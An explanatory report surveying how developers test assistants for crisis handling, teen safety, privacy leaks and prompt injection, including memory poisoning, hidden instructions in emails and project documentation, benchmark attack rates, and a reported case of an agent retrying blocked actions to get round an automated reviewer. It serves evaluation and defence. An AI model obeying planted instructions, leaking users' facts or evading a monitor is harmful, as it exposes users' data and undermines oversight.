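Conversations about a crisis are a small share of an assistant's use, but they involve many people. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reported OpenAI's estimates from October 2025. In a given week, 0.15% of ChatGPT users expressed suicidal intent, another 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% showed signs of psychosis or mania. For every 100 million users, 0.15% is 150,000 people. (The groups may overlap.)

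OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model that month and created tests for two of these problems. The emotional reliance test checks for answers that encourage unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT, and the mental health test covers the other problem. An automatic grader decides whether each answer breaks OpenAI's policy. The table shows the share of acceptable answers that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 before and after the update.

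| Test | August 2025 version | October 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Mental health | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Self-harm intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |

OpenAI chose difficult conversations, so the August score doesn't mean ChatGPT mishandled 73% of all mental health conversations. The gains on the first two tests are very large, but OpenAI wrote those tests while fixing the same problems, so they may make the update look better than an independent test would.

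OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) added test conversations in which signs that the user may be planning self-harm or violence emerge only across several messages. OpenAI tested the model alone and then with "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. Astra did significantly better than earlier models on all of these tests.

OpenAI's test of safety context, a form of memory built to protect people, comes closest to answering this section's question. But safety context covers only warning signs. ChatGPT's ordinary memory also holds hobbies, jobs and opinions, the kind of material that weakened safeguards in PS-Bench. In its account of the crisis tests, OpenAI doesn't mention switching that ordinary memory on.

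OpenAI also checks for false refusals. It found that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than the GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 models, gave more help with legitimate ones, and was less likely to refuse harmless requests or add judgmental warnings. Refusing more often could not have improved both safety and helpfulness.

Anthropic tests Claude's answers to single messages about suicide and self-harm, with no earlier conversation, as well as its answers in longer exchanges. According to Anthropic's post on users' wellbeing, it runs these tests without Claude's usual instructions to see the model's underlying tendencies. The single-message tests include no history, so they can't show how memory affects the answers.

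Claude Mythos Preview did better than Claude Opus 4.6 on one safety test and worse on another. *Section 8*, an outside summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card, reports that Mythos Preview scored 94% on longer conversations about self-harm, compared with 64% for Opus 4.6. It also reports that Mythos Preview gave harmless answers to 97.84% of single harmful requests overall, about 1.4 points lower than Opus 4.6.

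In June, Anthropic found that its next models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, had become worse at handling some discussions of suicide and self-harm. It addressed this largely by changing the instructions in its own app, claude.ai. Claude Opus 5, released in July, performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on wellbeing and child safety, and Anthropic reported that the model refused very few harmless requests.

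Anthropic again called the results mixed for the later Claude Mythos 5.1. The model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did. The instructions in claude.ai again improved its behaviour.

Meta puts self-harm and suicide in its most serious category of content. Its rules require Meta AI to refuse to give instructions or encouragement, and to direct a user who may be suicidal to crisis support. Meta reports that the assistant's violation rates stayed below its limits in both Instant and Thinking modes, in every language and format it tested, but it doesn't publish the rates. It also doesn't say whether the tests included a user history.

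Google has published less detail. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, complained that Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro often named a test without giving the result, though the same post found several such gaps in Anthropic's much longer report. Google DeepMind's five-day trial examined emotional attachment with memory switched on and found no sign that memory increased it, but five days may be too short for users to become dependent on the assistant.

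A developer could include memory in such tests by grading answers against everything a user has revealed. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) does this with real ChatGPT conversations from four countries in the Global South. One model collects lasting facts about each user, such as chronic illnesses, family situation and finances. A grader then reassesses the safety of each health answer using this profile. Advice to fast for a day might pass at first but fail when the profile includes diabetes.

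### Teenagers and age prediction

Age is personal information that can change many answers at once. Before release, Meta tests Meta AI against youth rules that apply on top of its ordinary content rules. It compares the results only with assistants that have a dedicated version for young people.

OpenAI tests its models in six areas for users under 18: self-harm, eating disorders, emotional reliance, sexual content, gore, and age-restricted goods or dangerous activities. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six, with the largest gains on eating disorders and on restricted goods and activities. OpenAI drew the cases from some of the hardest real conversations, so the scores don't measure how often ChatGPT fails teenagers in ordinary use.

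OpenAI ran these tests with its protections for teenagers switched on. When the age-prediction system is unsure, OpenAI gives the user the under-18 version. Adults can verify their age to get the full version.

Treating users of uncertain age as teenagers protects more teenagers but restricts more adults. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 users are under 18, and that the system recognises 90 of them but also mistakes 10% of the 900 adults for teenagers. It then restricts 90 teenagers and 90 adults, while 10 teenagers still get the adult version. If the system treated more of the uncertain cases as teenagers, it would miss fewer teenagers but restrict more adults. A full test of youth safety would therefore need to check how often the age prediction is wrong as well as how the model answers.

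Parents who link their ChatGPT account to their teenager's can switch off memory for the teenager. That prevents old conversations from influencing new ones, but the assistant may also lose a useful fact, such as an allergy.

Outside tests suggest that memory can be especially dangerous for teenagers. In August 2025, Common Sense Media (2025), an American non-profit that reviews media for families, published a risk assessment of Meta AI, which was then open to users as young as 13. It found that the assistant's memory centred on the most worrying parts of conversations, such as extreme weight-loss goals or self-harm, and that the assistant repeatedly brought them up. Meta AI also missed clear signs of a crisis and helped plan dangerous activities when testers prompted it.

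The same assistant refused legitimate questions about friendships, growing up and emotional support. Common Sense Media concluded that nobody under 18 should use it. The organisation's announcement describes the failures but not how often they occurred.

Meta AI had a different model by the time Meta published its Muse Spark results eight months later, but Meta's description of the youth tests doesn't cover what the assistant does with a teenager's old conversations. Testers could check this by giving a teenage account a history that includes an extreme weight-loss goal, then asking for breakfast ideas over several days. The assistant should not bring up the goal or help the user pursue it, but it should still consider the history if the user asks about skipping meals.

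## Does the model keep what it knows about a user where it belongs?

A stored fact can also harm a user when the assistant passes it on to someone else. Suppose an assistant knows a user's home address. It has to include the address when she asks it to order groceries, but should leave it out when she asks it to invite six colleagues to a meeting. Whether the assistant should share the address depends on who will receive it and for what purpose.

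Contextual integrity, which Helen Nissenbaum set out in a 2004 article, is the principle that information should flow only in ways that fit the setting in which someone shared it. Under this principle, a list of secret facts isn't enough to protect users. A courier needs a user's address but the user's colleagues don't, and a doctor needs a diagnosis that a landlord shouldn't see. Testers therefore have to judge each fact separately for each task.

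Many early tests gave the model one secret to keep and one fact to share. *AirGapAgent* (2024) came closer to real use, with 20 invented users, 26 facts about each, and a label for every fact in every scenario. Meta used a larger test of this kind on Muse Spark.

### How CIMemories works

Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025), in *CIMemories*, tested whether a model that knows a great deal about a user tells other people only what they need to know. The team, which included researchers at Meta, built and ran the test in four steps:

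1. **Profiles.** A program made up a name, age and address for each of ten adults. A language model then added facts about three events in each person's life, such as a promotion or a spouse's affair. The facts covered nine areas, including health, money and legal matters. Each profile has about 147 facts on average.
2. **Tasks.** The researchers wrote 49 tasks, each with a purpose and a recipient, such as applying to a bank's loan officer for a loan.
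3. **Labels.** GPT-5 labelled each fact as necessary or inappropriate for each task. It answered as three kinds of people: one who guards their privacy closely, one who weighs the benefits against the intrusion, and one who rarely worries about privacy. The researchers scored a fact only when all the answers agreed.
4. **Messages.** The model being tested received all the facts about one user, in a format taken from ChatGPT's memory, and wrote a message to the recipient. It did this five times for each task. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, then listed the facts that each message revealed.

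The researchers dropped tasks that had no necessary facts or no inappropriate ones, which left about 46 tasks per profile. The average task has 7 facts to share and 84 to withhold. The other 56 or so facts don't count because their labels were not unanimous.

The test produces two scores. Violations@5 is the share of a user's facts that the model reveals at least once where they don't belong. If a home address appears in just one of the five meeting invitations, the address counts as a violation. Completeness is the average share of necessary facts that the model includes in a message.

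As with the two rates in Meta's sycophancy test, neither score means much alone. A model that reveals nothing has no violations, but it can't help a user apply for a loan.

### Meta's results

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* gives these scores from April 2026:

| Model | Violations@5 (lower is better) | Completeness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 78.3% | 72.7% |
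| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.9% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.9% | 58.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.1% | 42.1% |

Muse Spark included more of the necessary facts than any other model, but it also put more than three-quarters of users' facts in the wrong message at least once. GPT-5.4 put far fewer facts in the wrong message, but it left out more than half of what recipients needed. Such omissions also fail users, for example when a loan application leaves out the applicant's income.

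Meta attributes part of Muse Spark's high violation rate to its general tendency to share more. That tendency can't fully explain the rate, because models that share a similar number of necessary facts can differ greatly in how much else they reveal. In the original study, Qwen3-32B had 57.6% completeness, almost the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro in Meta's test, but its violation score was 69.1%, nearly three times Gemini's.

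Newer models are not always better at keeping user information where it belongs. In 2025, Mireshghallah and colleagues measured violation rates of 25.1% for GPT-5 and 44.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. In Meta's later tests, GPT-5.4's rate was much lower than GPT-5's had been, and Claude Opus 4.6's was much higher than Sonnet 4's had been. These comparisons are rough because Meta ran its tests separately and because Opus and Sonnet are different lines of models.

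Small differences within Meta's table are also uncertain, because the test has only ten invented profiles. Muse Spark and Claude Opus 4.6 are 4.6 points apart, and ten different profiles might reverse their order. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 is much too large to dismiss for this reason. All ten profiles describe people aged 21 to 70, so the test doesn't measure how a model handles a teenager's secrets.

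The labels could favour GPT-5.4, since GPT-5 wrote them and models from the same company may make similar judgements. But GPT-5.4 also omitted most of the facts that GPT-5 had labelled necessary, so its low violation score probably comes more from sharing little than from matching GPT-5's judgements about what to share.

### Why a small leak rate produces a high score

Violations@5 is a strict measure because each fact has many chances to leak. Suppose a model reveals a particular out-of-place fact in 1% of its responses. Ten tasks with five responses each give that fact 50 chances to leak. The probability that it stays out of all 50 responses is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60.5%, so it has about a 39.5% chance of counting as violated.

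CIMemories gives each fact even more chances to leak. The published averages imply that a typical fact is out of place in about 26 tasks (83.7 × 45.7 ÷ 146.7), or 130 responses. At a leak rate of 1% per response, the fact would have about a 73% chance of counting as violated.

Run backwards, the same calculation converts Muse Spark's score of 78.3% into a leak rate of about 1.2% per fact, assuming every out-of-place fact is equally likely to leak in every response. Each message has about 84 facts to withhold, so a typical message from Muse Spark would contain about one fact that didn't belong, along with about five of the seven that did. GPT-5.4 would include about three of the seven and would reveal an out-of-place fact once in every 30 messages.

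Some facts leak more easily than others. GPT-5's violation score was 9.6% when it answered each of 40 tasks once, and 25.1% when it answered each task five times. If all facts had been equally likely to leak, the five-answer score would have been about 40% (1 − 0.904⁵). GPT-5 apparently revealed some of the same facts repeatedly. If Muse Spark does too, its average leak rate is probably higher than 1.2%.

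Such a severe measure still makes sense because a user can't take back a fact once a landlord or employer has read it, and someone who uses an assistant for years will send far more than 230 messages. GPT-5's violation score was only 0.1% after a single task, so a short test would have made it look almost perfectly discreet.

The test is lenient about partial disclosures. DeepSeek-R1 counts a fact as revealed only if the message states all of it explicitly. If a model tells an employer that the user is "recovering from a difficult diagnosis" without naming the illness, the test may record no violation. The score also gives every violation equal weight, however much harm it would do.

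### Which facts do models leak?

CIMemories reports leaks in messages from GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B. Some disclosed a tenant's suspended nursing licence to a landlord, the case number of a divorce to a human resources office, and an applicant's weight loss to a bank's loan officer.

Many other leaks involved information closely related to the subject of the message. When GPT-5 wrote to a university's financial aid office, it included the right kind of information, but not only the necessary details. It shared 81.7% of the necessary financial facts and, over five attempts, also revealed 14.3% of the financial facts it should have withheld.

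*PiSAs* (2026) found the same weakness in a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. When the model worked alone, it revealed personal facts unrelated to the task only 0.2% of the time. But it revealed private details 35.7% of the time when they were attached to facts it was supposed to share, and it revealed facts 42.9% of the time when they looked relevant to a decision but weren't.

Given these results, developers should include hard cases in their tests, such as a request for time off that should mention a medical appointment but not the reason for it. A home address in a meeting invitation is an easy case, because the address has nothing to do with the meeting. A developer that tested only easy cases might conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol almost never discloses too much.

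Sometimes the model should share only part of a fact. To recommend professional groups nearby, for instance, it may need to mention the user's city but not her street. *Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)* (2026) tests this by setting a limit on how precisely the model may state a private fact. The benchmark covers location, occupation, age, and race and ethnicity. So far it uses only single requests with one limit each, not long conversations or tasks for agents.

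An agent can also reveal a fact without writing it down. *SPILLage* (2026) checks what web agents click on as well as what they type. If an agent is buying a lamp for a pregnant user and opens the shop's maternity section on the way, the shop may guess that she is pregnant. CIMemories would miss this because it checks only the text of messages.

Models can also apply a user's preferences in the wrong context. A user who enjoys jokes in chats with an assistant probably doesn't want them in a letter to a court. *BenchPreS* tests whether models writing messages to other people apply a user's stored preferences only when appropriate. Models that followed preferences more strongly also applied them more often where they didn't belong.

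### Can developers make a model more discreet?

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to be careful. Mireshghallah and colleagues tested three instructions of varying strictness on GPT-5. The strictest told it to put privacy first and include only facts that the task would be impossible without. Stricter instructions reduced both violations and completeness, while an instruction that stressed getting the task done increased both. The wording mainly changed how much GPT-5 said and did little to improve its judgement about what to say.

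A version of Qwen3-30B that reasons before answering had fewer violations than the ordinary version, and its answers were almost as complete. Larger Qwen3 models also did better, but the gains levelled off as size increased.

Another approach is to edit the facts before the model sees them. In *PiSAs*, leaks fell substantially when the researchers removed the private details from each fact and added a note about its privacy. They don't consider this a practical solution, because someone first has to decide which details suit the task, and the model was supposed to make that judgement.

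Any improvement may also fade as the assistant learns more about its user. Mireshghallah and colleagues kept the number of necessary facts in GPT-5's memory constant and gradually added facts that it should withhold. Violations rose steadily, but completeness didn't change. A model tested with a short profile will therefore tend to look more discreet than it would be after a year of use.

Further training can undo earlier progress on privacy, even when nothing in the training data suggests a privacy problem. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) used CIMemories to test models before and after fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned to be more helpful could start disclosing sensitive details unprompted, for example by mentioning an inheritance dispute in a visa application. Developers therefore need to repeat the privacy test after this kind of training.

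Outsiders may have trouble repeating Meta's test. According to *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026), a large part of the released CIMemories dataset has empty labels. Many of the memories also make sense only alongside others, so it is hard to study the effect of rearranging or separating them.

### Why Meta set the result aside in April

Meta published its poor score but did not treat it as a problem for the launch. It reasoned that Meta AI could use information about its user but couldn't send it to anyone else. Even when users had connected their email or calendar, the assistant couldn't send an email or book an event. Meta therefore called the privacy risk "future-facing".

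This was a reasonable argument about messages that an assistant sends by itself, but some risk remained when users sent the messages themselves. CIMemories has the model write a message but not send it. A user who asked Meta AI to draft a letter to a landlord could have caught an unnecessary sentence about a suspended licence before sending the letter, but she could also have missed it.

The argument weakened within months. In April, Meta wrote that attacks through tools connected by users did not apply to its deployment. In July, it wrote in its report on Muse Spark 1.1 that they now did. An assistant that can act through connected tools can also disclose too much even when no one is attacking it. The July report repeats the sycophancy and honesty tests, but neither its contents list nor its scorecard includes a test of contextual privacy.

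In September, Meta released Muse, which Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes as an early step towards Meta's goal of "personal superintelligence". The next month, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced a model that remembers information about a user between conversations and looks up what is relevant to the task. Meta planned to use this model in Muse, first for subscribers. Meta had said in April that contextual privacy would matter for this kind of product, a personal agent with a long memory.

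Meta trained Muse Wonder not to share private information without permission, according to *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026). At launch, its model card assessed the risks of cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control, and Meta promised a fuller safety report "soon". Neither the training nor the April score, which is for an older model, shows whether Muse Wonder actually keeps private information private. Meta could run CIMemories on Muse Wonder to check whether the training worked, and publish both scores.

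### When one account's data reaches another

A fault in the software around the model can also expose a user's information to the wrong person, even if the model itself behaves correctly. Developers have to isolate each account so that one user can't see another's conversations or memories.

Meta AI had a fault of this kind until January 2025. When a user edited an earlier prompt to get a different answer, Meta's servers gave the prompt and answer an identifying number. Sandeep Hodkasia, founder of the security company AppSecure, found that changing this number brought up another user's prompt and answer. TechRadar's *Meta patches worrying security bug which could have exposed user AI prompts* explains that the numbers were easy to guess and the servers didn't check whether users were allowed to see what they requested. Hodkasia reported the bug in late December 2024. Meta fixed it on 24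 January and paid him $10,000. Apparently nobody had exploited it.

An ordinary software test can catch this bug. A tester creates two accounts, sends a prompt from the first, then logs in to the second and requests that prompt by its number. The server should refuse whatever the prompt contains, so nobody has to decide whether the conversation is sensitive, and a program can repeat the test after every change to the code.

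The test finds a bug only if someone thought to test the feature that contains it. Meta AI's bug was in the feature for editing prompts, so a test that only opened old conversations might have missed it. Developers need a similar test for every route to stored data, including memory, shared links and connected accounts.

None of these tests would catch an assistant putting a user's home address in a meeting invitation. The assistant is using her own data at her request, so every permission check passes. A rule against ever sending the address would prevent the mistake, but it would also block the grocery order, which needs the address. Testers have to consider what the message is for and run the test several times.

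CIMemories could not have found the 2025 bug, because it gives a model the facts about one invented user and has no accounts or servers to test. Hodkasia could still have read other people's prompts even if the model had scored perfectly. Data can also leak through prompt injection, which requires separate security tests.

A leak between users' accounts can also look like an invented fact. If an assistant mentions a daughter to a user who has no children, the model may have made her up, or a faulty memory search may have retrieved a fact from someone else's account. The model could not reliably recognise the stranger's fact, because it would arrive in the same form as the user's own memories. Testers can check for this fault by storing a unique, invented phrase in one account and searching for it in the answers given to other users. If the phrase turns up, the model is very unlikely to have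 invented it by chance.

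## Can outsiders attack a user through the model?

An outsider who can't log in to a user's account can still try to reach the data in it through prompt injection, by planting instructions in an email, web page or shared file that the user's assistant will read. The attack doesn't require a mistake by the user, who may never see the instructions.

### How a prompt injection works

When a user asks her assistant to summarise her email, the messages reach the model in the same stretch of text as the developer's instructions, her stored facts and her request. Training teaches the model to prioritise some parts over others, but it can still treat a sentence in an email as an instruction. George Chalhoub of University College London told Fortune (2025) that prompt injection "collapses the boundary between the data and the instructions". He warned that an attacker could use it to extract emails,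 steal personal data or access passwords.

*OpenAI Reveals How ChatGPT Now Fights Prompt Injection Attacks* (Lang, 2026) reports that early attackers put direct orders into Wikipedia articles, hoping an AI agent would follow them. OpenAI now compares the attacks to social engineering, in which a con artist talks an employee into breaking the rules. A message that looks like a colleague's routine request is harder to filter than a blunt command, because real colleagues send such requests too.

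An attacker can steal information this way only if the assistant reads text from outside, has access to something private and can send information out. A personalised assistant with connected accounts often does all three. It may be able to leak data without permission to send email, because the web address of a page it opens can carry data to whoever runs the site.

### Why memory makes an attack worse

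An ordinary injection usually stops working when the conversation ends. But if the assistant saves the attacker's text as a memory, the product will feed that text back to the model in later conversations, giving the attacker many more opportunities. If the assistant retrieves a planted memory in one conversation out of 20, it has about a 95% chance of retrieving it at least once in the next 60 conversations (1 − 0.95⁶⁰).

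Saving the text can also hide where it came from. If a hotel's email says the user loves the hotel, an assistant reading it has some reason to doubt the claim. But if the assistant's memory records only "loves this hotel", the model later sees what looks like the user's own opinion. Weeks may pass before this affects a recommendation, so the user is unlikely to connect the recommendation to the email.

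Attackers can also steal more personal information from an assistant with memory. In one of Meta's injection tests, the assistant has access to only a simulated user's name, email address and employee number. An attacker who stole a long profile like those in CIMemories would also get medical, financial and legal facts, and could use them to write much more convincing messages to the same user.

In the *MemSyco-Bench* experiment, a single mistaken memory made a model less accurate, and an attacker's false memory could reach the model in the same form. But the researchers inserted the memories themselves, so the experiment doesn't measure how often an attacker could get a false memory saved.

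An attacker's note might not need to contain anything suspicious, since even the harmless notes in *The Memory Trap* made agents less careful.

### How developers test for injection

The easiest test to run is a fixed set of attacks, worded the same way for every model. These sets go out of date. OpenAI, for example, dropped two of its older injection tests because recent models nearly always passed them. An adaptive attacker, usually another model, is harder to resist because it rewrites the attack after seeing how the assistant responded.

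Developers also use human red teams. In September 2026, OpenAI launched "dots", agents that work continuously in the cloud and follow up by email, text message and Slack. Before the launch, testers tried to hijack the dots by posing as colleagues, shopping sites and other automated agents. Companies can also pay bounties to outsiders who report weaknesses. Meta paid one for the bug that exposed other users' prompts, and it offers them for its agent Muse.

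Meta's main test is AgentDojo, a public benchmark with 97 realistic tasks in banking, travel booking, office work and an online shop. The assistant has tools for each setting, such as one that makes payments. Testers pair an ordinary task with an attacker's goal, such as transferring money to the attacker's account, and hide the attack in material the assistant reads while working. They check whether the assistant completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal. In its April 2026 tests, Meta replaced the benchmark's fixed attacks with an adaptive attacker, which was more successful.

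Meta also published results from Agent Red Teaming (ART), a private benchmark owned by the security-testing company Gray Swan. For each goal, Gray Swan picks attacks from a collection of strong ones and runs them itself. The table gives the April 2026 attack success rates after one attempt.

| Model | AgentDojo | ART |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 11.7% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
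| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Meta treated both results as a baseline for future products, since Meta AI still had few connections to other services. But Meta AI could already search the web, so Meta tested the risk from web search separately with a benchmark called Search-PI. In this benchmark, an attacker plants text in search results or web pages to make the assistant pass on a malicious link, leak the user's details, give a wrong answer or waste computing power.

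On the simpler set of 120 task pairs, a single attack attempt succeeded 22.2% of the time against Muse Spark, 27.1% against Gemini 3.1 Pro, 5.3% against GPT-5.4 and 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.6. On a harder set, where the attacker could plant text in several places at once, the success rate against Muse Spark was 77.3%. That set had only 30 task pairs, and Meta included it to represent rare, extreme attacks.

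A successful attack can be hard for the user to notice, because the model may complete the user's task as well as the attacker's. On the simpler set, Muse Spark completed the user's task in 92.9% of runs and the attacker's in 22.2%. These add up to 115.1%, so it completed both in at least 15% of runs. In Meta's example, the assistant correctly answers a question about the history of a drug, then offers a link that the attacker planted, presenting it as a way to check the sources.

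### How a small rate grows with repeated attempts

An attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At Muse Spark's ART rate of 6.7%, that chance is 50% after ten attempts and 99.9% after 100. Gray Swan measured the actual rates by trying up to 100 different attacks on each goal.

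| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 100 attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 6.7% | 31.8% | 66.6% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.0% | 9.4% | 45.5% | 63.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 9.4% | 32.5% | 70.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% | 2.2% | 21.7% | 18.1% |

Most of the measured rates after 100 attempts are well below the calculated ones, because some goals are much easier to achieve than others. Suppose that every attack works on one goal in ten and no attack works on the other nine. The success rate would be 10% after one attempt and still 10% after 100. (Rounding can explain why Claude Opus 4.6 is above its calculated rate. If its exact one-attempt rate were just under 0.25%, the calculation would give about 22%.)

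The model that is safer against a single attack attempt isn't always safer against repeated attempts. GPT-5.4 was slightly easier to attack than Gemini 3.1 Pro when the attacker had one attempt, but clearly harder when the attacker had 100.

There are other reasons why real attempts are not independent. An attacker can use a failure to improve the next attempt, and a developer who notices the attack can block similar messages. Users of the same assistant also share a model, so an email that works against one person's assistant may well work against thousands.

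Meta argued that the one-attempt rate was the most relevant to web search in Meta AI at launch. Outsiders couldn't yet reach the model directly through an API, which gave them less opportunity to refine an attack. They could still have practised on Meta AI through an ordinary account, but more slowly and with a greater risk that Meta's safeguards would interrupt them.

### What the newer models' results show

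By July 2026, Muse Spark 1.1 was much harder to attack than its predecessor. Meta published these success rates:

| Model | AgentDojo, 1 attempt | AgentDojo, 5 attempts | ART, 1 attempt | ART, 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 0.7% | 2.5% | 0.3% | 23.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.2% | 3.7% | 0.8% | 30.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 1.8% | 0.1% | 9.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.2% | 9.8% | 1.0% | 45.5% |

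The original Muse Spark's one-attempt scores in the July report are nearly the same as before, at 11.9% on AgentDojo and 6.1% on ART, so an easier test doesn't explain the improvement. Gray Swan ran GPT-5.5 below its highest reasoning setting, so that model might do somewhat better than the table shows. Gemini 3.1 Pro is the only Google model in either of Meta's reports, so these figures don't show whether Google has made similar progress.

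Muse Spark 1.1 did much worse on a new test for coding agents, in which an attacker tries to steal a secret key by hiding instructions in a project's documentation. On long, realistic tasks, the attack succeeded 24.2% of the time with one attempt and 68.2% with five. The five-attempt rates were 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8, 97.7% for GPT-5.5 and 99.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Agents routinely read this documentation, much as a personal assistant reads a user's notes, so planted text could affect many tasks.

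OpenAI's results also depend on who writes the attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 resisted attacks typed directly into the chat better than attacks that came through tools and outside content. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks in the company's own automated test, up from 96.23%. Gray Swan then tested Astra, with its safeguards on, using 1,810 attacks on coding, tool use and computer use. With up to 15 attempts per scenario, the attacks' success rate was 8.5% against Astra, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

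Astra's failure rate in OpenAI's own test was 0.21%. At that rate, there is only about a 3% chance that at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed, so Gray Swan's attacks were apparently harder to resist. OpenAI had also trained Astra against the same kind of automated attacker used in its own test, which may have lowered the failure rate there. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) covers a newer version of Astra.

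Anthropic's models have also improved. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on one of Gray Swan's injection benchmarks. According to Digital Applied (2026), adaptive attacks on coding tasks, with 200 attempts at each scenario, succeeded 0.41% of the time against the new generation, compared with 2.09% against Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the next system card, reports further improvement in resisting indirect injection.

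A good score in one setting may not carry over to another. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest attack success rates in Meta's April tests, and VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attempts succeeded against it in a restricted coding environment. But when the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. An assistant that shops or books travel on ordinary websites is closer to the computer-use setting than to the coding one.

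### Has any developer tested an attack across conversations?

OpenAI's tests of dots come close, because these agents keep working and receiving new messages. In each of 100 runs, OpenAI sent a dot 500 simulated emails, including 166 attacks written by another model. None of the 16,600 attacks made a dot disclose private information, forward mail or divert a payment. Attacks in the same run share a context, so they may not be independent. Counting each run as a single trial puts the success rate below about 3% per run with 95% confidence. If the attacks were independent, the limit would be about 0.02% per attack.

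In a second test, the attacking model kept revising one email in response to what the dot did. None of 2,638 attempts succeeded. OpenAI tested each new version on a dot with none of the earlier attack emails in its context. This shows the effect of each version separately, but it also removes anything harmful an earlier email might have left behind.

OpenAI has also tested malicious text planted in an agent's stored data. It put a message board in the agent's browser cache, with posts urging the agent to reveal private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of samples and Astra in none. However, the agent encountered the posts on a web page, whereas a poisoned memory would reach the model as part of its existing information about the user.

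Another test of dots ran a series of tasks in one persistent environment, with no attacker. Moderate breaches, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, rose from 8.6% of samples to 19.7% when the number of tasks in between increased from five to ten. A short test could therefore make a long-running agent look safer than it is.

In these tests, OpenAI did not check whether something an attacker got saved in one conversation affected another, and neither did Meta in its April and July injection tests. Anthropic lists prompt injection among its agent tests for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, but neither list has a separate category for memory poisoning.

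A full test would measure how often the product saves the planted text, how often it later retrieves that text, and how often the model then acts on it. If these rates were 20%, 50% and 30%, the attack would succeed 3% of the time (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3), and the developer could halve that figure by halving any one of the three rates. Testers would also have to repeat the later conversation with a clean memory to check whether the model would have given the same bad answer anyway.

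### Defences that don't depend on the model's judgement

Developers train models to resist injections and add detectors that look for them, but both can misjudge a cleverly written message. A permission limit still works when the attack has fooled the model. In April, for example, Meta AI couldn't send email, so no injection could make it forward a user's mail. Meta recommends three such limits to developers who build agents with Muse Spark 1.1:

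- **Tool allowlists** restrict the agent to named tools. An agent that summarises mail doesn't need one that makes payments.
- **Workspace isolation** keeps the agent away from files and accounts that the task doesn't require.
- **Egress filtering** restricts where the agent can send data, so that even if an attacker gets it to collect a user's details, it can't deliver them.

A developer could apply the same idea to memory by saving facts only from the user's own messages. This would keep out memories planted through email, but the assistant would also fail to remember a hotel booking unless the user mentioned it.

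Another defence is for the model to ask the user before a serious step, such as making a purchase. OpenAI tested this in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. When it gave GPT-5.6 Sol a policy on when to ask, unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%, and harmful outcomes overall fell from 18.8% to 8.0%. Astra's overall rate of harmful outcomes was already low and fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%. Its rate of data leaks stayed about the same (4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it).

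OpenAI gives this policy to the model as instructions, so the model still has to identify which actions need the user's confirmation. Software that blocks every payment until the user presses a button doesn't have that weakness. Even then, the user has to spot the problem, which is difficult if the assistant has saved a false account number and presents it as the usual one.

Human testers found weaknesses in how dots asked for approval and handled sensitive information. OpenAI changed the policy, and the changes worked in the scenarios it retested, including some where the user had told the dot never to ask permission. OpenAI released dots with some known weaknesses because attacks usually required a lot of preparation, plus either very permissive user instructions or advanced techniques. This fits OpenAI's advice, reported by Fortune, that users give agents specific instructions.

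OpenAI also uses a second model, Auto-review, to check certain actions before they run. Auto-review can make mistakes, and an agent may try to get round it. In one test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round it in 5% of runs after it had blocked an action, mostly by trying something similar again, while Astra never did.

### How testers measure what a defence costs

A defence can make an assistant less useful, so testers measure usefulness as well as security. In AgentDojo, they measure the share of the user's tasks that the assistant completes while under attack, which Meta calls utility. In April, Muse Spark completed 79.5% of these tasks with one attack attempt, and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 90.9%. A low score can mean that the attack disrupted the work or that the model would have failed the tasks anyway, so testers also need a score without an attack.

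A model can resist attacks without becoming less useful. On the harder Search-PI set, GPT-5.4 resisted more attacks than Muse Spark but completed fewer of the users' tasks (68.0% compared with 86.7%). Claude Opus 4.6 also completed 86.7%, and only 4.0% of the attacks on it succeeded.

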